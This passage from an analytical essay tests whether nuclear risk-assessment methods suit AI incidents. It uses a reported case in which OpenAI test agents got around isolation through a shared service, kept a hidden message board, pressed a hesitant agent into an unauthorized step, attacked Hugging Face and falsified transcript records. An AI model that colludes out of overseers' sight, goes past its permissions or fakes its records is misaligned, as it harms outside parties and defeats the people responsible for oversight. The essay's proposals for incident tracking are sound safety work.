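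OpenAI's report shows what monitoring can miss without a rule of this kind, although it does not present a safety case. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the agents' improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. That team, at least, therefore knew that two of the three assumptions above were false. The June alert also led investigators to the message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. When agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know how significant the communication was. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were communicating again the next day. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

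OpenAI now argues that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because many small changes can undo it. It plans to have its own AI models attack its research systems regularly to check that the most important guarantees still hold. This would test the assumptions on OpenAI's list much more often than incidents could. It would be less effective at testing assumptions that nobody had written down, a completeness problem that safety cases share with PRAs.

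### Does the nuclear method transfer?

The NRC's method depends on conditions that nuclear plants meet fairly well. AI systems meet some of these conditions only if analysts narrow the question, and they barely meet others.

The NRC can score every event against one end state, core damage. AI risk models have no common end state. Murray and colleagues measure economic loss, Anterola and colleagues refer to California's definition of a catastrophe, and Wisakanto and colleagues consider harm to society and the biosphere. Analysts can choose a narrower end state, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to an outsider's computers. Core damage is also an intermediate stage that may or may not lead to public harm, and the NRC uses it because analysts can define it clearly. However, a score for unauthorized access would not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

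The public does not know the exposure, but developers could supply it. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. The 1,200 that communicated would be 6 per cent of 20,000 agents, or 1.3 per cent of 90,000. It is harder to decide whether to count the attack as one incident or 700.

A deeper problem is dividing an AI system into separable barriers. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that analysts can break a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network this way. They add that an AI system can find failure paths that no diagram contains. One answer is to treat the AI model as a single component and draw the diagram around it. Network isolation, permissions, monitoring and human approval are ordinary engineered barriers that people can test one at a time. The model's tendency to attack outside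 systems can also be measured to some extent. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold in this test when it used ChatGPT's instructions and software. Nobody knows how far that figure would hold in other tests.

The barriers must also stay separate when agents try to get around them. In July they did not, because agents used one shared internal service to bypass both their isolation from the internet and their isolation from each other. An ordinary PRA can represent a shared support system, as models of instrument air at nuclear plants do, but only if someone has noticed the connection.

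Failure rates for AI systems also go out of date quickly, sometimes within a single training run. OpenAI found that in one of the runs behind the main model in the attack, the model tried to probe its surroundings at a rising rate. The list of what can go wrong should last longer, because successive models run in similar environments behind similar barriers. For example, OpenAI cleared the first message board when it rebuilt the shared service, and agents set up another within days. If "agents communicate between tests" had been added to the list in May, it would still have been correct in July.

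The assumption that failures are independent is much further from the truth for AI agents than for diesel generators. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, so they have the same weaknesses. They can also influence each other. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held back because it recognized that the next step was unauthorized, until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A calculation that treated each agent's chance of refusing as independent would have been badly wrong.

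Nuclear analysts would recognize this as common-cause failure, which they handled by adding terms for it to PRA and collecting data. AI analysts could treat all the agents that share a model and an environment as one unit. But they have only a few documented cases to work from, whereas the NRC has estimates of common-cause failure for dozens of kinds of component, based on decades of operation.

The last condition is that nothing in the system is trying to get past the barriers. This holds for equipment such as valves, but it did not hold for the agents OpenAI was testing. After OpenAI closed one route in early July, agents found another the day after testing resumed. The NRC's program avoids the equivalent problem by excluding security-related reports.

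Ozer and colleagues suggest adversarial risk analysis but leave it to future work. In this method, analysts estimate what an opponent wants and will probably try, instead of giving each barrier a fixed failure rate. The approach is reasonable in principle, and security analysts already use it for human attackers. But it requires an estimate of what an AI agent is trying to achieve, which was far from obvious in July. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the answer they had been asked to find, but they continued because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found it.

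An adaptive agent can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas METR describes altered outputs in the transcripts it was given. Anyone placing such an incident in a risk model would need records that the agents could not access.

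### A probability or a tally

These conditions matter much more for calculating a conditional probability of catastrophe, the AI equivalent of a CCDP, than for recording whether the risk model contained the incident. Only the calculation needs credible probabilities for every barrier that remained.

For the attack on Hugging Face, an analyst might decide that three things stood between the event and a catastrophe: the defenses of the companies under attack, the limited time the agents ran, and the fact that they wanted clues to a test rather than money or destruction. There is no good data on any of the three. If a reasonable estimate of the chance that each would fail ran from 0.01 to 0.5, the result could lie anywhere between

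0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

and

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 in 8.

By the NRC's standards, the first would barely qualify as a precursor, and the second would be more than a hundred times the threshold for a significant one. The calculation also assumes that the three barriers fail independently. Nobody knows enough to justify publishing a single figure from that range.

A tally records only whether the risk model had a place for what happened. The trial above required no probability estimates, and people who disagree with its answer can point to the row of the table they would change. The tally doesn't measure how close an incident came to disaster, so a harmless oddity and a near catastrophe each count as one misfit. An analyst can add a rough severity grade, as NASA's teams did for Shuttle anomalies, but the grade would be a judgment.

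### The smallest workable loop

A developer, a regulator and an outside analyst could produce such a tally with five things:

1. a risk model that the developer fixes and dates before the period begins;
2. a threshold that decides which events count as incidents;
3. an independent mapper who sorts each incident as modeled, a modeled class with a new failure mode, or absent;
4. a published rate of misfits per unit of exposure, a misfit being an incident in either of the last two classes;
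5. a deadline by which the developer must revise the risk model or explain in public why it has not.

The first requirement prevents the developer from adding an entry after an incident and then claiming to have foreseen it. A list of initiating events, barriers and the ways each barrier could fail would be enough for the risk model, even without numbers. The list should state its scope so that a mapper can tell which events the developer left out on purpose and which it overlooked.

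A workable rule would count as an incident any event in which an AI system gets past a barrier that the risk model relies on. The threshold should not depend on harm. The events at OpenAI in May injured nobody, but they would have been incidents under this rule. A rule based on the reporting laws of California or New York would probably have excluded them.

The mapper needs better access than outside investigators have had so far. METR's investigation was unusually open. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, and they say that no unexplained redaction affected their conclusions. But the seven questions that OpenAI and METR agreed on in advance did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, which a mapper would have to determine, or whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and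 says those agents were often unreliable. Its researchers acknowledge that they knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A mapper whose access depends on the developer's goodwill would face the same pressure every year.

METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Mapping an incident onto a risk model takes less work than finding its root cause, because the mapper needs to know which barriers failed but not why the AI model behaved as it did. An outside group could probably map all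 44 incidents if the developers had published their risk models.

The NRC allows 4 to 12 months for a precursor analysis, which would be too slow for AI. Agents at OpenAI first gained unintended internet access on 26 May and first broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, 46 days later. With a 30-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to revise its risk model by 25 June. The revision would have given the staff who handled the June alert and the July outage a written entry explaining why communication between agents mattered, though it would not have blocked anything by itself.

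### An invented year of incidents

To keep this invented example simple, suppose that a developer publishes a risk model on 1 January and leaves it unchanged for the year. Its agents have 40 incidents, and the mapper finds that 12 are misfits. On 1 July the developer replaces its AI model with a new version, which customers use for fewer hours at first.

| | January–June, old AI model | July–December, new AI model | Whole year |
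|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| Incidents | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Misfits | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Misfits as a share of incidents | 17% | 50% | 30% |
| Misfits per million agent-hours | 2.7 | 16 | 6 |

The list of 12 misfits is the most certain result. Each one shows something the risk model lacked, whatever the rate turns out to be, and the developer can start revising the model as soon as the first one is found.

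The annual rate of six per million hours averages two AI models that behaved differently, which limits its usefulness. Even if the underlying rate had been constant, the 95 per cent confidence interval from 12 events would run from about three to ten per million hours.

The sixfold rise after July is strong evidence that the risk model suits the new AI model less well only if the misfits were independent. The new model accounts for a quarter of the hours. If nothing had changed, the chance that eight or more of 12 independent misfits would fall in those hours is about 0.3 per cent. But if six of the eight came from one episode in which agents copied each other, counting that episode once leaves four misfits in the first half of the year and three in the second. The chance that at least three of seven would fall in a quarter of the hours is about 24 per cent, so there is little evidence of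 a change. The mapper therefore needs a rule for grouping related incidents, set before the year starts.

The share of misfits can easily fall without anything improving. If the developer also reported 160 minor incidents of familiar kinds, the share would fall from 30 to 6 per cent, while the number of misfits per million hours would stay at six. Because the share depends on which incidents are counted, the 30 per cent is not comparable with the NRC's finding that one precursor in five was unmodeled, which used a different threshold.

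A rate per hour of use can fall because low-risk use grows. If customers used the agents for another 8 million hours of simple spreadsheet work without an incident, the rate would fall from 6 to 1.2 per million hours, but the agents with access to sensitive systems would be no safer. To avoid this, the developer would have to publish separate rates for different tools and permissions, and with only 12 misfits, most of those rates would be based on one or two events.

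None of these figures gives the probability of a catastrophe or the share of the total risk that the model leaves out. The 12 incidents that did not fit the model could all be trivial, or one of them could matter more than the 28 that did.

The next year's rate would also depend on how the developer revised its list. If it added 12 specific entries, a lower rate would be some evidence that the list had improved. If it instead added a single broad entry, such as "an agent acts outside its instructions", almost every later incident would fit the list. To prevent this, the mapper would have to reject any entry that did not name what starts the event and which barriers the event defeats.
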